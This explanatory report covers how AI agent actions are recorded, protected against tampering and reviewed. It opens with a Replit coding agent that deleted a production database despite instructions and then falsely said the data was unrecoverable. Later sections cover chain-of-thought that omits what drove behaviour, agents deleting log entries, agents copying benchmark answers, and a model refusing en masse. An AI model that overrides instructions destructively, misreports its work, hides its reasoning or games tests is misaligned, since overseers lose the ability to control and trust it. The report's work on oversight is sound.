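In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to stop changing the code, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company profiles.

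When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote what looked like a full confession. According to Fortune (2025), it wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," and gave panic over empty database queries as a reason. It also said that nobody could recover the data.

That was false. On 18 July, in posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that he had been assured that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that all versions were gone. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The Stack reported that he also wrote that the company had backups and that a customer could restore a whole project with one click.

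Later accounts disagree on the details. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, whereas Lemkin wrote at the time that the rollback had restored it. The OECD's incident database entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), wrongly gives "permanent data loss" as a reason for listing the case, and its summary is marked as AI-generated. The agent did not write that entry, so a summary can be wrong even when it is independent of the agent.

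The agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about the recovery, and it was equally emphatic about both. To tell which statement was true, Lemkin needed evidence from outside the agent, such as Replit's list of backups or the result of trying the rollback. Reading the agent's account more closely would not have helped. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

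The evidence does not establish that the false statement was a lie, though many people, including Lemkin, called it one. SaaStr writes that the agent tried to conceal what it had done, but also that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Without that documentation, a model could easily generate a confident but false answer about backups. These accounts rely on posts and chat messages, and none includes an action record that might show whether the agent lied.

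The claim that the agent panicked is no better supported. It came from the agent, and SaaStr repeats it in quotation marks when explaining what went wrong. SaaStr also reports that the agent had direct access to the production database while doing development work, a cause that someone could verify and fix. An investigator who accepted the agent's confession would have had a motive that nobody can check and might have overlooked the shared database.

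Replit has since separated the two kinds of database and given the agent access to the documentation. Its *Data recovery* page now lists seven days of history for a production database on the Core plan, and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. A Core customer who believed a message like the one Lemkin received, and waited eight days, would no longer be able to recover the data.

### The agent's written reasoning

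Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Nadella calls access to it "non-negotiable", though not sufficient. He does not accept "neuralese", reasoning in an internal form that people cannot read, as an excuse for keeping a model's reasoning opaque.

If a harness stores this reasoning alongside the tool calls, it becomes part of the raw record, though it is still the agent's own account. Its advantage over an explanation like the one Lemkin got is that the model wrote it before acting, with the relevant material in the prompt. If the email agent had written "two customers match, so I will use both entries", an investigator would have found the fault quickly.

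Reasoning is faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow (2026)* describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer only through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when the prompt also affects the answer directly. Researchers test for this direct effect by adding a misleading hint to the prompt. In the failure the paper treats as typical, the model changes its answer to match the hint, while its reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model did not need the reasoning, even if the reasoning looks sensible.

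Such failures are common. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several studies in which models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it, and another in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites more encouraging work, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that a model can appear faithful and still leave out key factors, and that how easily people can monitor reasoning varies sharply between model families. An operator that switches providers therefore can't assume that its experience with the old model's reasoning applies to the new one.

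The encouraging result is also the one most at risk as models improve, because a stronger model can do more without writing down its reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what three leading developers had disclosed by October. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, and a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete with no written reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models. The developers mostly ran these evaluations privately and used different methods, so outsiders cannot rank the three companies or easily repeat the evaluations. *Evidence & Trends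 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, also concludes that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Many operators never see the reasoning in full. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared providers' documentation in May. OpenAI gave customers a summary of the reasoning and a count of its length, but not the text. Anthropic offered the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models provided nothing by default. An operator that stores a provider's summary has no original to check it against. Davies and Bearman say developers withhold the text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. They propose giving access to qualified third parties, which would help auditors but not an ordinary company that has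 to answer a complaint. Under the terms documented in May, a customer of OpenAI's reasoning models could not meet the condition that Nadella calls non-negotiable.

The reasoning is still worth keeping where an operator can get it, provided that readers give more weight to signs of wrongdoing in it than to their absence. If the email agent had written that it would spell out the account number to get past the filter, and then done so, the two entries would be strong evidence of evasion. Innocent reasoning is much weaker evidence of innocence, because a model can leave out what drove its behaviour. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise particular content in the reasoning during training, a model may learn to keep its intention out of the text and continue the behaviour.

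### The people in the record

The record of the email run contains a request that J. Marsh typed, how long P. Lin took to make a decision, and personal data about two customers. Making the record more readable also exposes these people more.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, a category much wider than agents. Forty-seven per cent said their organisations used records from these systems to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described employees who had become depressed or less focused, and one blamed an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18 per cent thought reuse of the data was a concern for their own record-keeping.

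The paper's title refers to a process in which an organisation rearranges work to make it recordable, and the people involved then adapt to being recorded. In the paper's example, employers tracked office attendance by counting swipes of an entry card, and some staff responded by swiping in and leaving again. Amazon then set a minimum visit of two hours. In the survey, 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent had seen people change data in bulk to meet their targets, then change it back after the audit.

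However, of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive, and some said staff had become more careful. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel describing their own workplaces, and more junior staff might have described them differently. The survey is good evidence that records meant for one purpose get used for another, but weaker evidence of how often this does harm.

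A record becomes less informative when the people in it have a reason to perform for it. Lin took three minutes and 22 seconds to approve draft 2. An auditor might use that interval to ask whether Lin read the draft properly. If a supervisor uses the same interval to rank managers by speed, the managers will learn to approve faster, and their approvals will mean less. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies restricting the use of such records for watching workers. Besides being fairer to staff, such policies would help agent operators keep their records informative.

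Records also contain information about customers and strangers. Forty-one per cent of the respondents' organisations recorded information about users, and 29 per cent about employees of other organisations. Data protection law commonly requires an organisation to collect only what a stated purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. This conflicts with the auditor's interest, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter in a dispute. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of a police face recognition system that deleted images of people it did not recognise. The deletion protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

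No setting satisfies both interests completely. Shi and DiFranzo recommend limiting what records are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept, and having a way to extract only the evidence a given dispute requires. The action identifier helps with extraction, because a reviewer who has the number of one email can open that action without opening the rest of the day's customer data. The company still has to store that data, though, and a thief or a prying administrator could read more than one entry.

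### Approvals that nobody reads

An approval in the record is supposed to show that a person made a judgement. But with permission gates, people often approve actions faster than they can judge them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of the prompts that asked permission for a single action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. The same users could be critical when the question deserved thought, and they rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

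To test attention more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in finding that people review commands poorly, because it published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a real database might do better. Even so, a record marked "approved" after the fiftieth prompt of the day is weak evidence that anybody considered the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review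 high-stakes changes to production systems.

Some actions have no individual approval. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. When such a rule allowed an action, the record should identify the rule. Otherwise, a reader may mistake a permission granted months ago for a decision about that particular command.

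Each approval would be worth more if requests came less often and at better moments. Shi and DiFranzo propose asking before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, and showing the approver what will change and whom it affects instead of asking "shall I proceed?" If the harness stores exactly what it displayed, an auditor can later judge the decision against the information the approver had. In the email run, Lin saw a polite message about a late order, with an address in it. A line above the draft saying the address belonged to a different customer would have given Lin a reason to stop.

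## How a record is protected against alteration and loss

The entry recording P. Lin's approval of draft 2 is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since. The company keeps the record and may be embarrassed by what is in it, so Dana Reed has no reason to assume that the company hasn't altered it.

Nadella asks for "tamper-proof" evidence, which would mean a record that nobody can change. Whoever runs the machine can overwrite the disk or throw it away, so real systems can offer only tamper-evident records, in which a change leaves a mismatch that a checker can find. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) calls it impractical to stop people from altering or destroying digital records in their own custody, and aims for detection instead.

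### Four levels of protection

Intact evidence is one of the five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for a record, and they grade it on four levels.

At the lowest level, records have no protection, and anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace. Most agents are at this level, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). They keep a simple text log that a malicious tool can overwrite.

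An append-only record accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. How well this protects the record depends on what enforces the rule. The software in *memorywire* (2026), a proposed format for agents' memory, only adds rows to its audit log. But the log is an ordinary database file, so anyone who can write to it can delete rows. An operating system or a storage service can enforce the rule more strictly.

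Each entry in a hash-chained record contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so editing an entry breaks its link to the next one. In a signed record, the recorder also adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the entries without relying on the company's own system.

This scale grades only the mechanism, not who controls it. An append-only store at another company may protect better against a dishonest operator than a signed chain whose key is on the operator's own server.

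### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The hashes below are invented and have only four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
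|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate blocked draft 1, which contained an account number | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | P. Lin approved draft 2 | 7c1e | b25a |
| 3 | Mail server accepted draft 2 | b25a | 19f4 |

The recorder computes each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. Suppose an employee changes entry 1 to "Agent discarded draft 1" to hide the near miss. A checker hashes the new text with the previous hash, 0000, and gets 4d03. The entry still lists 7c1e, so the check fails at entry 1.

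The employee can replace entry 1's hash, 7c1e, with 4d03. Entry 1 now passes, but the check fails at entry 2, which still lists 7c1e as the previous hash. Changing that value to 4d03 changes entry 2's own hash to e870. The employee then has to put e870 into entry 3 as its previous hash, which changes entry 3's own hash from 19f4 to 52bb.

After that, every check passes, and nobody can detect the forgery by examining the chain alone. But an outside auditor who received 19f4 on the day of the email can detect it, because the chain now ends in 52bb. The auditor's copy also shows if someone has cut entries off the end, which the checks would miss because a chain that stops at entry 2 is still valid.

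### Signatures and outside copies

Signatures make it harder for the employee to alter the record undetected. The recorder signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who edits the file without the secret key cannot sign the new hashes. The company can still sign them if it holds the key, and so can an intruder who steals it.

*NovaFabric* (2026) bases its system for agent records partly on a scheme that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999 to stop an intruder from forging earlier entries. After each entry, the machine computes a new key from the old one and then erases the old one. An intruder who takes over at three o'clock can forge entries from then on, but cannot recover the key for two o'clock. The scheme does not protect against a company that kept a copy of the first key, so for a dispute with the company, someone else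 has to hold a recent hash.

The outside holder of the hash could be an auditor, a public log or a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the time. The holder learns nothing about customers from it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed permissions, uses a timestamp authority. If the authority is qualified under EU law, courts presume that the stamped checkpoint is intact. Entries made since the last outside copy remain exposed, so sending copies more often leaves fewer entries at risk.

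### Proving one entry among a million

Suppose the company wants to prove to Dana Reed's lawyer that Lin's approval was in the record. With a simple chain, the company may have to supply the hash data for every later entry so the lawyer can follow the links to the end. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

To build a Merkle tree, the recorder hashes every entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, called the root. In a record of eight entries, the proof for entry 3 consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. To check the proof, a verifier hashes entry 3, then combines the result with each of these hashes in turn, hashing again after each step. If the final hash equals the root that an outsider already holds, entry 3 was in the record.

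Each doubling of the record adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a record of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The lawyer sees no other customer's data.

Crosby and Wallach adapted the tree to a log that keeps growing. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed only 3 kilobytes of data to prove that an event was present, where a classic hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Because they assumed that the log's keeper was entirely untrustworthy, they also required proof that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged. These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. If the keeper knows that nobody will check an entry, it can alter that entry without being caught, and Crosby and Wallach say that such a log is not tamper-evident at all.

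### From web certificates to language models

The best-known use of these trees is certificate transparency. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the genuine website of, say, a bank. A criminal might trick an issuer into granting a certificate in the bank's name, so issuers enter certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested. According to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), a post to a cryptography mailing list, the logs use Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach describe. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates, and applies the same approach to agents' actions.

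A dishonest log keeper could still show one version of the log to the bank and another to browsers, and both versions would pass every check. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the roots they receive. Alternatively, independent witnesses can sign each root before anyone accepts it, as in *NovaFabric*.

Major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a criminal. But an agent's email reaches Dana Reed whether or not anyone logged it. To create the same pressure to log, a company would need a mail gateway that refuses any message without a receipt from the log.

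*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hash chain that records a model's history, including its training data, evaluations, releases and the people who approved them. Its software starts the chain from the fixed word "GENESIS", and a checker recomputes every hash and reports the first entry that fails. For the email, the trail could show which model version was in use at 14:02 and who had approved its release. Nian and colleagues point out that it would not cover tool calls, retries or handovers within the run. In its basic form, the trail also has the same weakness as the three-entry chain, because anyone who can edit the file can recompute every hash from "GENESIS". Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection.

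### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder they built for agents' actions, which combines chains, trees and outside copies. Each entry has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. The approval and delegation fields would fill two of the gaps in OpenTelemetry's conventions. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

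The recorder chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It hashes each tree's root together with the previous batch's hash, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It then writes the new 32-byte hash to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. The content stays off the blockchain, encrypted with a separate key for each entry, so the company can show an auditor three entries out of 1,000 without revealing the rest.

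| Per event | Plain text log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to record | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Slowest 1 per cent take at least | 31 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Storage | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The slow cases occur when the recorder closes a batch and signs a blockchain transaction, which a live system could do in the background. Fast recording also helps a forger, who could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute at 48 microseconds per entry.

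Storing the batch hashes for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. If an agent takes one action per second, batches of this size leave up to 100 seconds of actions without an outside copy. Batches of ten cut that to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

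To test detection, researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught the edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those to the final event, which has no successor to hold its hash. The resulting detection rate of 90 per cent therefore depends on the choice of positions. The Merkle tree also detected changes to the final event. When the researchers created a second, conflicting version of the log, checking that version alone never exposed it, but comparing it with the blockchain always did.

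Most of the test data was synthetic, with only 38 events from real coding runs. The team also did not compare the blockchain with a timestamp authority, which they say may be cheaper and simpler where both sides already agree on whom to trust. They consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough for internal audits. This limits the blockchain's use largely to disputes between organisations that have no trusted third party in common.

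Protection against alteration can conflict with a duty to delete. If Daniel Reed asks the company to erase his address, removing it from a chained entry breaks the chain. Agent Flight Recorder chains only a hash of the content, so the company can destroy the entry's decryption key and leave the chain intact. Anyone who has the key for the whole batch can recompute the keys of individual entries, so the company has to deal with that key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data protection law.

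### What a valid chain cannot show

Cryptography can show that an entry has not changed since the recorder committed to it, but not that the recorder captured every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which an agent's log has a valid chain and valid signatures but lists three outgoing emails with attachments, while the mail gateway's log lists four.

Zhao proves the general point with two possible histories. In one, the agent sent three approved emails. In the other, it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so no method that reads only this log can tell whether every email was approved. Giving the last hash to an outsider does not help, because the outsider then holds the hash of an incomplete log. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a harness's own log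 flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

An outside log does not always show who performed an action. In the invented case, a person could have used the agent's email account, so the agent may not have sent the fourth email the gateway recorded. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

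Cryptography also cannot show that what went into the record was true. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a tool return a false time to three coding agents, which accepted it in all 15 runs. A hash chain would preserve the false time just as well as the correct one. Similarly, a signed entry that reads "approved by P. Lin" may prove that someone used Lin's account, but not that the person was Lin.

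A valid signature is also reliable evidence only if the key holder is honest. If a company invents an entry before hashing it, the record will pass every later check. The company could also delay sending hashes to an outsider until it knows whether anyone has complained. A fixed schedule for sending hashes makes such delays visible if someone watches for them.

### Where the recorder should run

A record is harder to protect if the agent can write to it. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, the harness writes the transcript to files that the agent's own tools can change. An agent that can run commands on the same machine, with the same user's permissions, can access the harness's files too. Even without ill intent, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete old logs because they look like clutter. An agent following a planted instruction might also delete the entries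 that would reveal that instruction.

The recorder should run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine. It should accept new entries from the harness but give the agent no way to edit old ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST calls for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The people who administer the agent should not also administer the log, because one careless or dishonest administrator could then damage both.

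A separate recorder still misses any action that bypasses it. Zhao recommends sending consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control, such as a mail gateway, and having that component keep its own log. The company can compare that log with the agent's. An email that appears only in the gateway's log suggests that the agent failed to record it, while one that appears only in the agent's log may have been made up or not delivered.

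### When part of the record is missing

Records can also disappear without an attacker. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which several processes wrote to one log at the same time. With two processes, 9.66 per cent of the records disappeared without an error message, and with eight, 31.32 per cent did. Passing all entries through a single writer avoids these collisions. If the harness also numbers each action before sending it to the log, a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbers.

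A hash cannot restore lost content. If the company loses the text of draft 2, the hash can only confirm that a copy from elsewhere is genuine, so the company needs a second copy on another system. If no copy survives, an auditor should be careful about what to infer from the gap. In another of Zhao's invented examples, a storage migration wipes out an hour of approval records, leaving one email from that hour without a record of approval. Zhao treats the lost log as a record-keeping failure that does not prove the email broke the rules.

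Sometimes only the agents' text survives, for instance when someone pastes a report by several agents into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide a signal in the text that shows which agent wrote each part. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates by probability. The method gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts those probabilities. An auditor who has the keys slides a window along the text, tests which agent's key fits best, and marks where the writer changes. In the paper's tests, the signal did not significantly change accuracy on arithmetic and school maths problems.

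In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues report two results for this method that measure different things. With four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of the tokens to the right agent. After all agents' names were removed, "agent-level attribution" was only 21.51 to 24.45 per cent. Removing the names does not explain the gap, because the auditor had no names to work from in the first test either.

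The higher figure measures how often the hidden signal identified who wrote each piece of text. The lower one measures how often a model could name the agent responsible for a failed task, using a transcript in which the signal had supplied the missing names. This is hard even with a complete transcript, because an agent may write a faulty paragraph from bad data that another agent supplied. The same procedures were right only 33 to 54 per cent of the time with all the original names in place, and at most 4.17 per cent of the time with neither names nor signal. The signal therefore recovers a good part of the accuracy lost when names are removed, but the result is still wrong more than three times in four. An investigator could use it as a lead but not as grounds for blame.

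The method also requires every agent to add its signal while writing. The operator must be able to adjust the model's probabilities, which customers who use a model through a provider's interface usually cannot do. Heavy rewriting erodes the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. The method cannot recover anything that left no text. In the email run, if the email were long enough, it might show which of several agents wrote the line with Daniel Reed's address, but it would not show that the gate had blocked draft 1 or that Lin had approved draft 2.

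## How well reviewers find failures in agent records

Even when a record is complete and protected, a reviewer still has to find the fault in it. This involves three tasks: noticing that something went wrong, locating the step that caused it, and explaining why. In the email run, Dana Reed noticed the problem. An investigator would then have to find the step that caused the email to include Daniel Reed's address, and work out that the agent had searched by surname and mixed up two customers.

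A company only has to notice an agent's failure to warn the people affected. To repair the agent, it also has to find the step where the failure occurred, and to judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, it needs to know why it happened. Monitor models detect failures, and researchers also use language models to locate and explain them. These AI reviewers are much worse at locating the exact step than at naming the component responsible.

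### What pass rates leave out

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known answers. Developers usually report only the share of tasks an agent passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure can misstate what an agent can do, fail to predict how it will perform in real use, and hide dangerous actions in runs that ended correctly.

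Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline as their case study. In this benchmark, an agent works as an airline's customer service desk. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and must follow a written policy. They examined records from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used a score called pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task five times out of five. An agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of independent attempts has a pass^5 of only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

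The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger models did relatively badly. Two AI reviewers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the records alongside the policy and the answer key and judged whether each failed run deserved to fail. The researchers then checked every task by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. The answer key conflicted with the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or the grading was wrong in the other eight. Removing those tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, so the original score had understated the agents' reliability by nearly half.

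Dropping tasks that agents fail raises any average, so the result depends on whether those tasks were faulty. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6 per cent on the 25 excluded tasks, which is consistent with an agent being able to do the right thing and still fail them. A team at Amazon had also checked the benchmark by hand and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on the other team's list.

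Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 score, but the records also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the airline's policy when a customer kept pressing for an exception.

A score can also be too high. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used a language model to search the records from some of the benchmarks for shortcuts and errors. One harness, supplied with the official version of the airline test, turned out to contain worked examples copied from the test itself. The team had already finished its runs with that harness and had to discard the results. A high score would not have revealed the leak, because a capable agent would also have scored well without it.

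The same search found eight cases in which agents on a web research benchmark had looked up the published answers instead of doing the research. It also found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card details.

Refusals can distort scores in the other direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records from nine models, which attempted each of 71 hacking exercises ten times. About 30 per cent of the records from one model, labelled B4, were some 800 messages long. In those records, 95 per cent of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal into the tool for submitting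 answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

B4's pass rate counted these refusals as failures even though B4 had not tried the tasks, so anyone using the rate to judge how dangerous the model was would have underestimated the danger. A chart of record lengths was enough to raise suspicion without anyone having to read thousands of long records. However, the Institute read only a sample of failed runs from ten tasks by hand, and it did not validate the AI scans it used to classify messages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also used AI tools to find and fix cheating in its tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

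### How often AI reviewers notice a problem

Kirgis and colleagues tested their AI reviewers against their own list of 25 faulty airline tasks. GPT-5 found 23 but also flagged 12 sound tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged nine sound tasks. Both models had the answer key, which a company reviewing a live agent would not have.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested AI reviewers on a wider range of records, from coding, research, hacking and customer service. The reviewers looked for four flaws that can make a test result meaningless. People then graded a sample of the same records, and the researchers adjusted the results for the way they had chosen the sample. GPT-5.4 performed as follows:

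| Flaw in the test | Flawed runs it flagged | Other runs it flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could get at the answer | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 14% | 62% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 3% | 37% |
| A tool was broken | 74% | 11% | 16% |

Broken tools were hard to judge because commands fail in most runs, and judging a failure requires knowing whether the test's designers intended the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same instructions, flagged only 17 per cent of the runs with broken tools. Mohl and colleagues made little effort to tune the reviewers and regard their results as a lower limit on what such reviewers can do.

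The human grades are an imperfect standard because the graders could see the AI reviewers' output while they worked, sometimes disagreed, and might have missed some flaws without help. In one software repair record, an agent searched the project's history at around its 69th message, found the official fix and copied it, comments included. A person skimming the record might have taken this for a competent repair.

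### Rare problems in millions of runs

The flaws in these tests were fairly common. Serious failures in a deployed agent may be much rarer, and with the same error rates, a larger share of alerts would then be false. In the example of the company with 10 million runs a year, 100 runs disclose private data. If its monitor model flags 99 per cent of those runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it will raise 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real.

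In general, the share of alerts that are real is

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of runs with a problem, s the share of those that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. When p is tiny, almost everything depends on f. Raising the company's detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would add one true alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones.

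The monitor is still very useful. At ten minutes each, a person could read all the alerts in about 1,700 hours, which is less than one working year, compared with more than 800 years for all the records. The workload grows quickly if the monitor is less precise:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Time to read every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 33 hours |
| 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1,700 hours |
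| 3% | 99 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours (25 working years) |

In tests by Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4's lowest false-alarm rate was 3 per cent, and at that setting it missed three-quarters of the flawed runs. A monitor for private data could do far better, because an account number in an email is easier to recognise than an unclear answer format. But the company should measure the monitor's false-alarm rate on its own harmless runs before deciding how many people to hire.

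These times apply only if people stay attentive. Someone who has dismissed 100 false alerts may well dismiss the next alert too, just as Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many harmless prompts. A second monitor model could check the alerts before a person sees them, though it would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first.

In practice, the company would not know that its monitor caught 99 per cent of the problems, because the alerts don't include the ones it missed. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring the detection rate well enough to be usable takes about 100 confirmed cases. To find that many, people would have to read about 1,000 records if one run in ten has the problem, and about 10 million, which is every run of the year, if one in 100,000 does.

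Showing that a problem is rare takes almost as much work. Suppose 5 per cent of runs have a flaw and a human reader catches 80 per cent of these flaws. The reader then has a 4 per cent chance of finding a flaw in any one record, and a chance of 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5 per cent, of finding none in 75 records. Seventy-five clean records are therefore reasonable evidence that fewer than one run in 20 is flawed. By the same calculation, the company would need about 375,000 clean records, or 31 working years of reading, to show that fewer than one run in 100,000 discloses private data.

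### Finding the step that caused the failure

Once a reviewer knows that a run failed, they can search that run's record for the mistake. The benchmark Who&When (2025) made this search a standard test for AI reviewers. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step at which the run went wrong. Its records show what each agent wrote but not the prompt and context it received.

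In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably locate the fault in at least 21 per cent of those runs. They built a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure how much the missing inputs matter. Its 220 failed runs come from two teams of agents that answer research questions and a single agent that repairs software. The records include the full input, output and any tool logs for every step, along with metadata about the system, such as its code and each agent's instructions and tools. For each failure, experts labelled the decisive step and the component responsible, which could be an agent or a part of one, such as its planner.

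Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the decisive step is that miss, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Under this rule, the decisive step in the email run would be P. Lin's approval at 14:06:12, not the search or the draft. The rule is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but if a company fixed only the decisive step, it would retrain the manager and the agent would continue to mix up customers.

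The researchers gave an AI reviewer different amounts of evidence about the same failures. The reviewer could browse the record with simple tools and knew the correct answer to the task.

| Evidence available to the reviewer | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, plus the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Record without metadata | 57% | 23% |
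| Record without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Record without either | 54% | 17% |

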